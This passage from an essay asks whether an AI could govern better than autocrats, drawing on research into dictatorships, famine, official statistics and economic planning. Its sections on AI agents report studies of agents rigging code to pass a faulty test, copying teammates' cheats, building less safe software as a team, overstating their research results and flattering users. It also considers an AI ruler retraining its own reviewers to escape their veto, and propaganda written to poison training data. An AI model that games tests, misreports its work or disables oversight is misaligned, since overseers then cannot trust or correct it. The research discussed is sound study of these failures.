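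Autocracies with a legislature grew slightly faster, but, surprisingly, those whose legislature could question and investigate the ruler grew slightly more slowly. Either result could be due to chance. But when Knutsen put all the institutions into one model, the negative effect of legislative constraints on growth became statistically significant. An earlier study by Joseph Wright, which used data covering far fewer years, had found that legislatures with real power help growth.

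The period may explain some of the disagreement, since landowners with little interest in factories dominated many nineteenth-century legislatures. If so, the power to block a ruler helps the economy only when the people who hold it want growth. A party may do better than a legislature because its members expect to govern after the current leader leaves, and so have reason to care about the country they will take over.

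Checks on a ruler also seem to affect how readily a country goes to war. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argues in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) that insiders in some dictatorships can punish a leader for a foolish war, much as voters can. She distinguishes civilian "machines", where political elites have influence, from juntas, where officers do, and from regimes under an unchecked boss or strongman, such as Saddam Hussein (University of Wisconsin–Madison profile, *Jessica Weeks*). Weeks found that machines were no more belligerent than democracies. Officers are readier than civilians to use force, and under a boss or strongman nobody can reliably restrain or remove a reckless leader. The path to becoming a strongman also favours people who are comfortable with violence.

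Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, and stayed in power after both wars went badly. But Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet leadership removed him in 1964, and his risky decision to put missiles in Cuba was among their complaints. An AI that ruled one country among many could start a losing war and nobody at home could remove it, though an AI that ruled the whole world would have no foreign state to attack.

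### Whether personal rule causes slow growth

Economic trouble may also cause personal rule, since a slump or a rebellion may give a leader the excuse to take emergency powers. Blattman and colleagues guard against this by allowing for four years of past income in their equation, as the original did. With the power-consolidation measure, their estimate of the penalty fell from 1.6 per cent when they allowed for only one year of past income to 1.2 per cent with two years, 1.0 with four and 0.9 with eight.

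Trouble before the change of regime therefore seems to account for about two-fifths of the apparent penalty, and including earlier years removes little more. Allowing for the disruption of replacing a leader also hardly changed the penalty.

Past income doesn't capture everything that affects later growth, however. If businesspeople see a civil war coming, and a general uses the same threat to seize power, investment will fall after the takeover for reasons that have little to do with how the general rules. Knutsen measured growth five years after he measured institutions, which helps somewhat, but he warns that reverse causation may still affect his results and regards none of them as conclusive. The bias can also go the other way. Vladimir Putin weakened the checks on his power during an oil boom, when he was popular, and cases like this make personal rule look better for growth than it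 is. Reverse causation probably explains a good part of the raw gap between the two kinds of autocracy, but not all of it.

### A ruler made of copies

Whatever its formal powers, an AI ruler could operate as thousands of copies rather than as one person. Some copies could draft policies, others could look for flaws in them, and a council of copies could vote on the result. On an organisation chart, this might look more like Mexico's ruling party than Mobutu's personal rule.

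Mexico's ruling party could restrain a president because its other members came from different regions and heard different things, and many of them wanted to hold office next. Copies of one AI model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. The copies can read different files and play different roles, and a little randomness makes their answers vary, but any false belief or blind spot that training left in the model is in every copy.

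Suppose one copy of an AI gets 10 per cent of decisions wrong. Nine independent judges with the same error rate, voting by majority, would be wrong less than once in a thousand decisions. Now suppose 8 per cent of decisions involve a blind spot that misleads every copy, and the other mistakes are random. A vote among nine copies would remove almost all the random mistakes but still get 8 per cent of decisions wrong, and adding more copies would not help. As with averaging correlated estimates, the vote would be only slightly more accurate than a single copy and far less accurate than nine independent judges.

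The example assumes that the copies vote independently. In practice they would read each other's work, and recent experiments suggest that this can make a group of copies perform worse than a single copy.

### How teams of AI agents behave

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, models that use software tools to work through a task on their own. Reward hacking means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code was bound to fail. The agents' instructions were not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or it could cheat by rigging its code to produce the wrong answer the test required.

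In most of the experiments, every agent was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When working alone, 7 per cent of the agents cheated. In teams, agents could see what their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Agents that rarely cheated alone therefore made the same wrong choice together, so errors that had been independent became correlated.

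The cheating also spread without official approval. Vaid placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the cheating did not always last.

Copies could still police each other to some extent. When another copy of Luna acted as reviewer, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, although the same model often copied them as a worker, so a copy's job can evidently change its behaviour a lot. But about a third of the workers who then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway, even though the reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats.

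Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially early. In one experiment, with a single cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two warnings. But once the record listed a cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. A government of copies would need its dissenters to speak up before a bad decision became official. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a real government of AIs would go wrong.

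Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied a different failure. They asked agents running on Anthropic's models to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between saving money and saving lives. Sometimes one agent did all the work, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

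The teams built less safe software. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. The gap therefore did not consistently shrink or grow with model capability.

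On the sepsis task, much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Programmers kept to their own part of the job and were less likely to test the finished system or repair a danger they had noticed. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across all the models, but fell to about 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the system, found the harm and tried to fix it. The same behaviour explained less of the gap on the news task.

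Srinivasan and colleagues then tried various remedies. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for dangers, and a group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the system's safety requirements and also to make one agent safety lead, with authority to change any part of the project. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent.

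This result gives some support to people who distrust committees, because the single agent was safer than the team and the best remedy gave one member, the safety lead, more responsibility. But the safety lead worked alongside a manager with other duties, towards a goal that people had set. The role was closer to an independent auditor with real powers than to a king. A government made of copies would probably do better with a few such auditors than with a general instruction to watch each other.

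### Different models, roles and training

The ruler's designers could combine models from several companies instead of using copies of one model, train some specifically to find faults, and give each a different task. Some evidence suggests that the models would behave differently. Most of those that Vaid tested readily copied an accepted cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. One such model might give a team the early warning that proved so useful. However, Vaid tested each model separately and ran no live teams that mixed them. Another 2026 study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so designers could not assume that one company's model would always be the honest one.

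Models from different companies also resemble each other, since they learn from much the same text and their makers copy each other's methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Mixing models would probably make a council's errors more independent, but by less than one would expect from the number of members.

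Separate roles have better support so far. Vaid's reviewer recognised cheats that the same model often committed as a worker. Srinivasan and colleagues had teams write business proposals, some for ethically dubious clients such as a predatory lender. With one older model, adding an ethics lead from outside the chain of command raised the proposals' ethics scores above those of an agent working alone.

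All these arrangements depend on reviewers staying independent, and human institutions often lose their independence. On the power-consolidation measure in Blattman and colleagues' data, about 3.4 per cent of institutionalised autocracies became personalist in a given year. At a steady rate, about half would do so within twenty years. Human leaders usually need time to do this because they have to bribe, frighten or replace party officials and generals one at a time. An AI ruler with control over its own reviewers could retrain them all at once. Preventing that would require giving the reviewers, or some human body, a veto that the ruler could not remove, and the AI would then no longer rule alone.

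## Why bad news fails to reach an autocrat

A reviewer with a secure veto needs accurate information to use that veto well, and a ruler needs it too. Autocrats often don't get it, even when they want the truth. People who fear the ruler hide what they think, and people who want something from the ruler report whatever will help them get it.

### Fear and flattery

In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his 1998 book on dictatorship, the economist Ronald Wintrobe explained that a dictator can make people obey and cheer but cannot find out whether they mean it. The emperor Nero often played the lyre in musical contests, but no judge could safely mark him down, so winning taught him nothing about how well he played. Similarly, the more people fear a ruler, the more carefully they hide their discontent, and the less he knows about who might turn against him. If he responds with more repression,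 people hide more and he learns even less.

Timur Kuran, another economist, calls this hiding of real views preference falsification. It misleads the public as well as the ruler, because people judge a government's unpopularity partly by how many others complain. Ten citizens might all hate the regime but differ in courage. One will protest alone, two will join once they see two others protesting, and the remaining seven need to see three, four, five and so on up to nine, respectively. The first person therefore protests alone, and the regime looks safe. Then a rise in bread prices makes one of the pair willing to join a single protester. The other member of the pair now sees two people protesting and joins them, and the rest follow one by one.

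In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd that officials had assembled to cheer him. Some people in the crowd booed, and four days later a firing squad shot him and his wife.

Repression also keeps the opposition uninformed, which partly protects the ruler. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) models a regime so repressive that neither side knows how popular the dictator is. He may send police against a threat that doesn't exist or hold them back when the danger is real. But his opponents don't know how many people would join them either, and a dictator may accept his own ignorance to keep them ignorant too.

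Officials may mislead even a ruler they do not fear. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that an employer can give workers a reason to mislead simply by rewarding good work. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains that this problem arises when nobody will ever learn the right answer, because the employer can then judge a report only by how close it comes to the employer's own, rougher estimate.

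Suppose a governor has inspected the fields and believes the harvest is 60 thousand tonnes. If he has no idea what the minister expects, 60 is also his best guess at the minister's estimate, so he reports it. If he has heard the minister predict 100, he will earn most by reporting 100. If he has only a vague hint, he will report something in between. The minister then mistakes the influence of his own guess for confirmation. The minister could pay the governor the same whatever he reports, but this would remove the reason to inspect the fields as well as the reason to flatter. Prendergast found that firms may sensibly accept less effort in exchange for honest reports, and that conformity tends to centralise decisions.

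### The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961

China's famine killed between 16.5 million and 45 million people, more than any other famine in history. It came during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise quickly and farm through huge communes. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) traced much of it to how the state collected grain. After the autumn harvest, each collective delivered its quota, mostly to feed the cities, and fed its own members from what remained. The government had banned private grain storage and trade and stopped peasants from moving away, so if a collective delivered too much, its members went hungry.

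Planners set each quota at the start of the year and hardly changed it afterward, whatever the fields produced. They estimated how much a place would harvest, subtracted what its people needed for food and seed, and claimed the rest. They based the estimate on verified figures for past harvests. Verification often took more than a year, so in practice the figures were at least two years old.

Local leaders under-reported harvests to keep grain for their villages or themselves and to hold down future quotas, but over-reported them when they wanted promotion or felt pressure to meet a target. Meng and colleagues point out that a fixed quota gives a government some protection against false reports, because a leader gains less by lying when the report does not change what his collective owes. The inflexible quotas that worsened the famine may therefore have been partly a defence against such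 lies.

The countryside as a whole had enough food. Output per person fell by about 15 per cent in 1959, but rural people still had an average of about 2,300 calories a day after the state took its share. Meng and colleagues estimate that, given the number of children and old people, about 800 would have prevented mass deaths and about 1,900 would have supported heavy labour and healthy growth. Since millions starved, some places must have had far less than others.

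Death rates were higher in regions that grew more grain per person, but only in the famine years. Official harvest figures were unreliable, so Meng and colleagues predicted harvests from weather, soil, land and population. To guard against false death figures, they also checked 511 counties in the 1990 census and found that those with better natural conditions for grain had fewer survivors from the generation born during the famine.

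They explain the pattern with a simple example. Two farming regions and a city each need 100 tonnes of grain. In four years out of five, region A grows 250 tonnes and region B grows 170, and in the fifth year both harvests are a fifth smaller. The planners want everyone to eat equally well on average, so they set quotas from the expected harvests:

| | Expected harvest | Quota | Harvest in a bad year | Left to eat in a bad year |
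|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 240 | 106 | 200 | 94 |
| Region B | 163 | 29 | 136 | 107 |
| City | 0 | receives 134 | 0 | 134 |

In the bad year the country needs 300 tonnes and has 336, yet people in region A starve because the planners collect as much as usual from both regions, even though region A has lost 50 tonnes and region B has lost 34. Meng and colleagues estimated how steeply deaths rose in real provinces between 1954 and 1964 as harvests fell short of expectations. They roughly calculate that rigid quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's deaths.

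Ambition may explain some of the rest, but the best-known estimate of its effect can no longer be relied on. James Kung and Shuo Chen argued in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011) that provincial leaders who were only alternate members of the party's Central Committee took more grain than full members because they had more to gain from promotion. They attributed about a sixth of the excess deaths to this difference in rank. The American Political Science Review warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that errors may make the article's core findings unreliable, and Kung and Chen say the original data are unavailable.

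Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared officials who ranked close to the line between full and alternate membership, who should have been much alike in other ways. The difference in grain collection near the line was three times the average difference between all full and all alternate members. This is better evidence that careers affected how much grain officials took, though it doesn't measure how many people died as a result.

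Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of false reports and rigid quotas. If audits missed exaggerated harvests from earlier years, the inflated figures raised later quotas, so false reports may account for part of the 32 to 43 per cent. The central government blamed local leaders for exaggerating, which excused its own decisions. At least one accurate warning did reach the top leaders. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, raised the danger at a party meeting in July 1959, months before that year's grain collection, but other leaders did not believe him, and Mao dismissed him from his post. A purge in 1957 had already removed many of the statisticians who might have settled the matter. The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, when a large share of the victims had already died.

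The economist Amartya Sen argued that no major famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a reasonably free press. Newspapers report hunger early, and a government that faces an election risks losing if it ignores them. India suffered a major famine under British rule in 1943 and none on that scale after independence, although it stayed very poor. Critics dispute a few cases, such as Niger in 2005. Sen stressed that a free press does much less about ordinary malnutrition, which rarely makes the news. He and Jean Drèze calculated that because India's normal death rate was higher than China's, the extra deaths every eight years or so outnumbered those from China's whole famine.

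### Growth figures and night-time lights

Places grow brighter at night as their economies grow, and it is hard for a ministry to falsify what a satellite records. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, used this to check official statistics from 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. In simplified form, he estimated

ln GDP = b·ln L + d·(A × ln L) + other terms

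where L is the brightness of a country's lights and A measures how autocratic it is. The coefficient b gives the percentage rise in reported GDP that goes with 1 per cent more light in a fully democratic country. If autocracies reported as honestly as democracies, d would be zero. Martinez found that it was positive, so the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies. He estimates that they overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent. A Becker Friedman Institute summary gives the example of true growth of 2 per cent that a government reports as 2.7.

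The method assumes that growth produces as much extra light in an autocracy as in a democracy. That could be wrong if, for example, autocracies favoured industries that need little lighting. But the gap remained after Martinez allowed for economic structure, urbanisation and electrification. According to an early version of the paper, the gap was also wider when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth or before elections. Differences in industry would not easily explain that timing.

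This makes the earlier comparisons look worse for autocracies. Institutionalised autocracies reported average growth of 2.3 per cent a year between 1960 and 2010, almost the same as democracies. If these autocracies exaggerated their growth by 35 per cent throughout, the true figure was about 1.7 per cent.

Some autocrats may know the truth and publish false figures to deceive everyone else, but their statisticians and governors have reasons to deceive them too. Stalin's government executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census because it disliked their results, and whoever ran the next one knew they could be killed for reporting an unwelcome number. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that local GDP figures were "man-made" and that he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead.

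### How autocrats try to find out

Dictators censor the news to stay in power, but they also need information to survive (Egorov and Sonin 2024), so some tolerate a partly free press. Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Sonin argued in 2009 that independent journalists help a dictator see which officials are failing, but also help citizens learn how bad the government is and act against it. A dictator whose income comes from oil loses little when his officials are lazy, so he has less reason to risk allowing independent journalism. In the 2009 paper's data, autocracies with more oil had less press freedom. By the same reasoning, an AI ruler that did not need people's work would have less reason to allow a free press.

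Other autocrats run secret opinion polls and petition systems because, as Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, they want to know what the public thinks without letting the public know it too. Polls help only if people answer truthfully. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this in China with a list experiment. Half the respondents see, say, three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a statement of support for the government. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, about 60 per cent agree with the added statement, although nobody has revealed their own answer to it. When the researchers asked directly, more than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party. The list experiment put support between 50 and 70 per cent.

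A ruler can withdraw all these remedies when the news gets worse, which is when he most needs them. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) note in *Spirals of Delusion* that Chinese censors once seemed slow to delete complaints, perhaps because leaders found them useful, but that Beijing's growing emphasis on social harmony makes this tolerance harder to sustain. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which the problem reinforces itself. Repression makes a dictator safer for now but means he would lose more if he fell, so he values loyal advisers over able ones and makes more mistakes.

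### What an AI ruler could measure

An AI ruler would have advantages here. Chinese planners waited more than a year to learn what a province had harvested, whereas an AI could estimate the crop from satellite images before the harvest and lower the quota the same week. That might have prevented many of the deaths that Meng and colleagues attribute to rigid quotas. An AI ruler could also read every petition and promise never to punish anyone for bad news.

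The promise would help with fear but not with ambition. If the AI hands out medicine or steel according to need, every hospital and factory gains by exaggerating its needs, so the AI has to deter lies while leaving honest bad news alone. Let g be the gain from a successful lie, q the chance that the AI catches it, and f the penalty. Lying does not pay as long as

f ≥ g(1 − q)/q

If a lie gains the liar 10 and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least 90 to deter it. If an AI catches nine lies in ten, a penalty of about 1.1 is enough. A ruler that detects most lies can therefore be lenient, which gives people less to fear. This may be the best reason to expect an AI to hear more of the truth than a dictator does.

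Punishing false reports works well for tonnes of wheat, which the AI can check. Pain, effort and a firm's real costs are harder to check, and punishing every wrong figure would also punish people for honest mistakes. Some of what people know never enters a report because they cannot easily put it into words.

Measuring things directly does not stop people from gaming the measure. Farrell and colleagues report that during Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved poor villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics, and that some of those people later fell back into poverty. This happens in democracies too. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that when the British government told English hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours, some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the clock would not start. Night-time light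 is a good measure of growth partly because nobody is rewarded for it. If an AI ruler rewarded provinces for brightness, governors would keep lights on to get the reward.

The AI could combine hundreds of measures, change them often or keep them secret. Secrecy would make the measures harder to game, but people would not know what the government wanted from them and could not challenge a judgement without knowing its basis.

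### When people know they are being watched

China's experience with automated censorship suggests that even an AI that could observe nearly everything would still need reports. The political scientist Eddie Yang used a real company's model for detecting politically sensitive content to score 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. In the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang reports that such AI becomes less accurate as past censorship and repression increase. People learn to avoid dangerous subjects or, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes, to discuss them in code, so the AI has few examples to learn from.

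Giving the model more censored posts hardly helped, according to Farrell. Adding posts by Chinese-language Twitter users, which the Chinese government did not censor, improved it significantly. But this remedy depends on people beyond the regime's reach, and there would be no such people if one AI governed the whole world.

Yang studied a state that punishes dissent, and an AI that punished nobody for their opinions would get better data. Still, people may become cautious even when a watcher has never harmed them. Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles related to terrorism, which were legal to read, fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent after June 2013, when newspapers revealed the scale of American online surveillance. People would have more reason for caution if the watcher also decided who got an operation or a house. People answer list experiments more frankly because they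 believe nobody can trace their opinions to them, and an all-seeing ruler would struggle to convince them of that.

Surveillance also produces false alarms. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* points out that any system for predicting threats needs a threshold, and lowering it means flagging more innocent people, while raising it means missing more real threats. In a country of a million adults, 100 of them plotters, a system that catches 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 99 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. If the government acts against all of them, it gives many loyal citizens a reason to hide more from it.

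Farrell and colleagues argue that AI can deepen an autocrat's errors because the AI's decisions affect the data it later learns from. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but prejudice once led the police to send 60 of their 100 patrols to one. That district will produce about 60 per cent of arrests, and an AI that assigns patrols according to arrests will send 60 there again, so the records will seem to confirm the prejudice every year. The people affected could protest, sue or vote in a democracy, but in an autocracy the error may stay invisible to everyone with the power to correct it.

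Farrell later called that essay's claims "plausibility claims". The essay is also about tools that human autocrats use, not an AI that governs. A capable AI ruler would know about this kind of loop and could break it by sending some patrols to randomly chosen districts. But it could only test the beliefs it thought to question, and people harmed by its other beliefs would need some way to make it listen.

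### False reports to the AI and from its agents

Governments already influence the answers AI systems give, often without intending to. Companies in democracies train their models on text from the web, and Yang and Margaret Roberts argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that foreign censorship and propaganda can influence the results. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models' answers are more favourable to governments when given in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Other differences between countries might explain this, so they also trained a model further on Chinese state-coordinated media, and its answers became more favourable to the Chinese government. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified state media from all 136 countries in training data, and found that models' answers also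 change when they look up such articles.

Some propagandists now seem to write mainly for machines. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes the Pravda network, a Russian operation that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood AI training data. TildeOpen's developers filtered their Russian-language data to keep propaganda out of the language model. An AI that controlled the world's budget would attract far more propaganda, since every industry and region would gain by influencing its decisions. It could filter its sources too, but it might discard true reports that contradicted its beliefs, as Mao's circle dismissed reports of poor harvests.

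An AI ruler would also depend on reports from its agents, and those reports may be inaccurate even though the agents have no careers to protect. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that models' write-ups of their own research overstated the results. Exaggeration is easy to spot when the right answer is known, but a ruler with millions of agents working on new problems would often have no such answer to check their reports against.

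Prendergast's theory suggests one way training might produce such reports. Developers often train models on human ratings, and a rater who cannot check an answer may prefer one that sounds successful or agrees with the rater's own views. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that five AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, and that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. Models have changed a lot since then, but developers still have to reward work they can't fully check.

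The ruler could have other agents repeat a random sample of the work, which would take far fewer resources than sending inspectors to every Chinese village. It could also examine its agents' reasoning and keep complete records of what they did. These checks should catch invented experiments and careless arithmetic. They would be less effective at catching a false belief that the inspector shared because it was a copy of the agent.

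## Whether one AI could plan for a whole society

Even if every governor, factory manager and AI agent reported honestly, an AI ruler would still have to decide how much steel should go to railways and how much to hospitals, and whether next year's engineers should build dams or houses. Between the 1920s and the 1940s, economists argued over whether any central authority could make such choices well. They had a socialist planning board in mind, but most of their arguments also apply to an AI ruler.

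### Planning without prices

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not plan rationally because it would have no prices for machines, land and materials. Suppose a city needs electricity. Engineers could build a dam, which takes 300,000 tonnes of concrete and floods some farms, or a coal plant, which takes 20,000 tonnes of steel and needs miners every year. The planner wants the option that leaves more resources for other uses, but has no common unit for comparing the two. In a market economy, their costs can be compared in money, and the price of concrete reflects what other builders would pay for it. A state that owns every cement works and every dam never buys concrete from anyone, so no such price forms. Mises accepted that people might still buy bread and shoes in shops, but planners could not work out the value of a cement works directly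 from the price of shoes.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could find the missing prices by trial and error. The board would post prices, and the managers of state firms would have to use the cheapest mix of inputs at those prices and expand production until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would raise the price of steel if it ran short and lower the price if it piled up.

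Suppose that at a price of p, factories order 120 − 2p tonnes of steel and mills produce 4p. The board first sets the price at 10, so factories order 100 tonnes and mills make 40. If the board raises the price by 1 for every 10 tonnes of shortage, the next price is 16, which cuts the shortage to 24 tonnes. The price then rises to 18.4 and 19.4, and approaches 20, where orders and production both equal 80. The board can do this without knowing why anyone wants steel, but it has to judge how large its corrections should be. If it changed the price by 4 for every 10 tonnes of shortage or surplus, the price would go from 10 to 34, then to 0.4, then to 47.

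Lange thought a board might find the right prices faster than a market, since it could see the whole economy at once. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, he added that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second. No country ran his scheme in full, so the shortages of the Soviet bloc are not a direct test of it.

### Knowledge that stays where it is

Friedrich Hayek thought Lange had assumed that the hard part was already solved. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the facts a planner needs are scattered among many people. Much of what they know concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipping agent may know that a steamer will leave half empty on Thursday, which is useless information by Friday. A mechanic may hear that a bearing is about to fail but be unable to describe the sound.

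Prices let people act on each other's knowledge without sharing it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing whether a mine flooded or somebody found a new use for the metal. Hayek doubted that a planning board could imitate this by setting prices through trial and error. The board would have to price thousands of steel products that differ in grade, shape, place and delivery date, and it would have no chance to correct the price of a turbine built only once, to order.

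Market prices also have faults. A factory's costs leave out the harm its smoke does to neighbours, and a rich person can outbid a poor person who needs something more. Hayek's argument shows what a planner loses by abolishing prices, but an AI ruler need not abolish them. A Night Watchman AI would leave shops and firms alone, and a more active ruler could tax the smoke and give poor people money. The argument would then apply only to the decisions the ruler made itself. Elected governments already make many of the same decisions, such as how large the army should be, without a market price to guide them.

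### What greater intelligence would solve

This debate mixes up three obstacles: the amount of computation planning requires, knowledge that nobody has recorded, and preferences that people form only when they choose. Intelligence helps with each to a different degree.

Computation is the easiest problem for a planner to solve. In a 2012 essay, the statistician Cosma Shalizi considered how hard it would be to compute an optimal plan for an economy with 12 million products. With standard methods, the work grows roughly as the number of products to the power of 3.5. If a computer needs one second for 12,000 products, it needs 1,000^3.5 seconds for 12 million, or about a thousand years. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, who defend planning, reply that most products use only a few others directly, so a planner can find a good approximate plan far more quickly. Faster machines and better algorithms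 keep reducing the time needed, and a very capable AI would presumably improve both.

But the economy would also grow more complicated, because machines multiply the situations a planner has to consider, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) point out in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. If every firm has its own AI that invents products and changes suppliers hourly, the planner has to keep up with all of them. An AI ruler could avoid this by forbidding the firms' AIs from innovating so much, but people would lose the inventions.

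AI can reduce the second obstacle a good deal. Sensors can record the half-empty steamer, and an AI interviewer can ask a billion people what they know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI can also capture skills people cannot put into words, by learning from recordings of experts. They think knowing who likes peppermint ice cream no longer gives a shopkeeper an advantage over a distant head office with detailed sales data. They expect people to keep an advantage for a while in rare cases, where there is little data, and in decisions that depend on reading a face or a voice. Both advantages should shrink as models get better at learning from a few examples.

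Some useful knowledge has yet to be discovered. For example, no one knows whether a town would use a night bus until somebody runs one. A more intelligent planner would guess better and need fewer trials, but it would still need some, and it would have to notice that a night bus was worth trying. In a market, anyone who can borrow the money for a bus can test the idea, even if every expert thinks it foolish.

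Greater intelligence helps least with working out what people want. The economist James Buchanan argued in 1982 that people form their preferences by choosing, so even a very clever observer could not read them beforehand. Someone asked how much extra rent a shorter commute is worth may have no answer until they have two flats to compare. Answers to hypothetical questions are also unreliable. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they actually paid. In the median study, people overstated the amount by 35 per cent, and in some studies the gap was several times larger.

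An AI could predict many choices before people made them, as shopping websites already do. But its predictions can be trusted only as far as they have matched real choices, and that record would become outdated if people stopped choosing. For bread and flats, the simple solution is to give people money and let them buy what they like. This does not work for a national park or a war, because one decision applies to everybody. People form their views on these by arguing with each other.

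AI may be able to help people deliberate. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a language model read group members' private opinions and wrote a joint statement for them. Members preferred its statements to ones written by people, and the process helped them converge. The same review describes experiments in which messages from GPT-3, now a very old model, raised support for policies such as a smoking ban by 2 to 4 per cent. An AI ruler that helped people form their preferences could therefore also shift those preferences towards what it already planned to do, perhaps unintentionally.

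People may also think less carefully about a question if their answer isn't binding. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks democratic processes by how much power they transfer. At the lower levels, citizens' assemblies inform an authority or draft rules that it can veto. Their decisions are binding only from the third level up. By definition, an AI ruler could never go beyond the second level.

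### When central control pays

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask when it is efficient to centralise decisions. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in a chain. Each manager decides how much effort to put into learning what the neighbourhood likes. Joint direction multiplies the value of that effort by λ, and α is the share of the value that a manager could earn without the chain.

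The parties divide the profit so that each receives what it adds, averaged over every order in which they could have joined the business. If headquarters owns the cafés, the part of a manager's reward that depends on ownership is λ/6. If the managers own them, it is 1/6 + α/2, where the α/2 is there because an owner could carry on alone if talks with the chain broke down. Central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive when λ/6 is larger, which means

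λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is more efficient whenever this condition holds. If a manager alone could earn a fifth of the value, α is 0.2, and the condition holds only if joint direction multiplies the value of effort by more than 1.6.

With N managers and a headquarters that can keep track of only K cafés, the condition becomes

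λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

With 100 cafés and the same α, central control is efficient only if λ exceeds 6 when headquarters can follow 20 cafés, but that threshold falls to 1.2 when it can follow all 100. AI raises K, the number of cafés headquarters can follow, and so makes central control efficient in many more cases.

All this assumes that headquarters can obtain what the managers know. If the knowledge stays in a manager's head, the result reverses. The café is then worth nothing to headquarters without its manager, and taking it away from them only weakens their reason to learn. This is Hayek's argument in mathematical form. A ruler that relies on collecting local knowledge may find that people stop acquiring it once somebody else makes all the decisions that depend on it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have a similar worry about education.

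Their evidence comes from retail chains. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each branch when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store stocked. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

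These companies show that central planning can work on a large scale, but they plan inside a market. Walmart knows what a lorry costs because other firms are bidding for lorries, and when a chain plans badly, its customers go elsewhere. A single planner running the whole economy would have no outside prices to consult and no rival shops, so it would face the problem Mises described.

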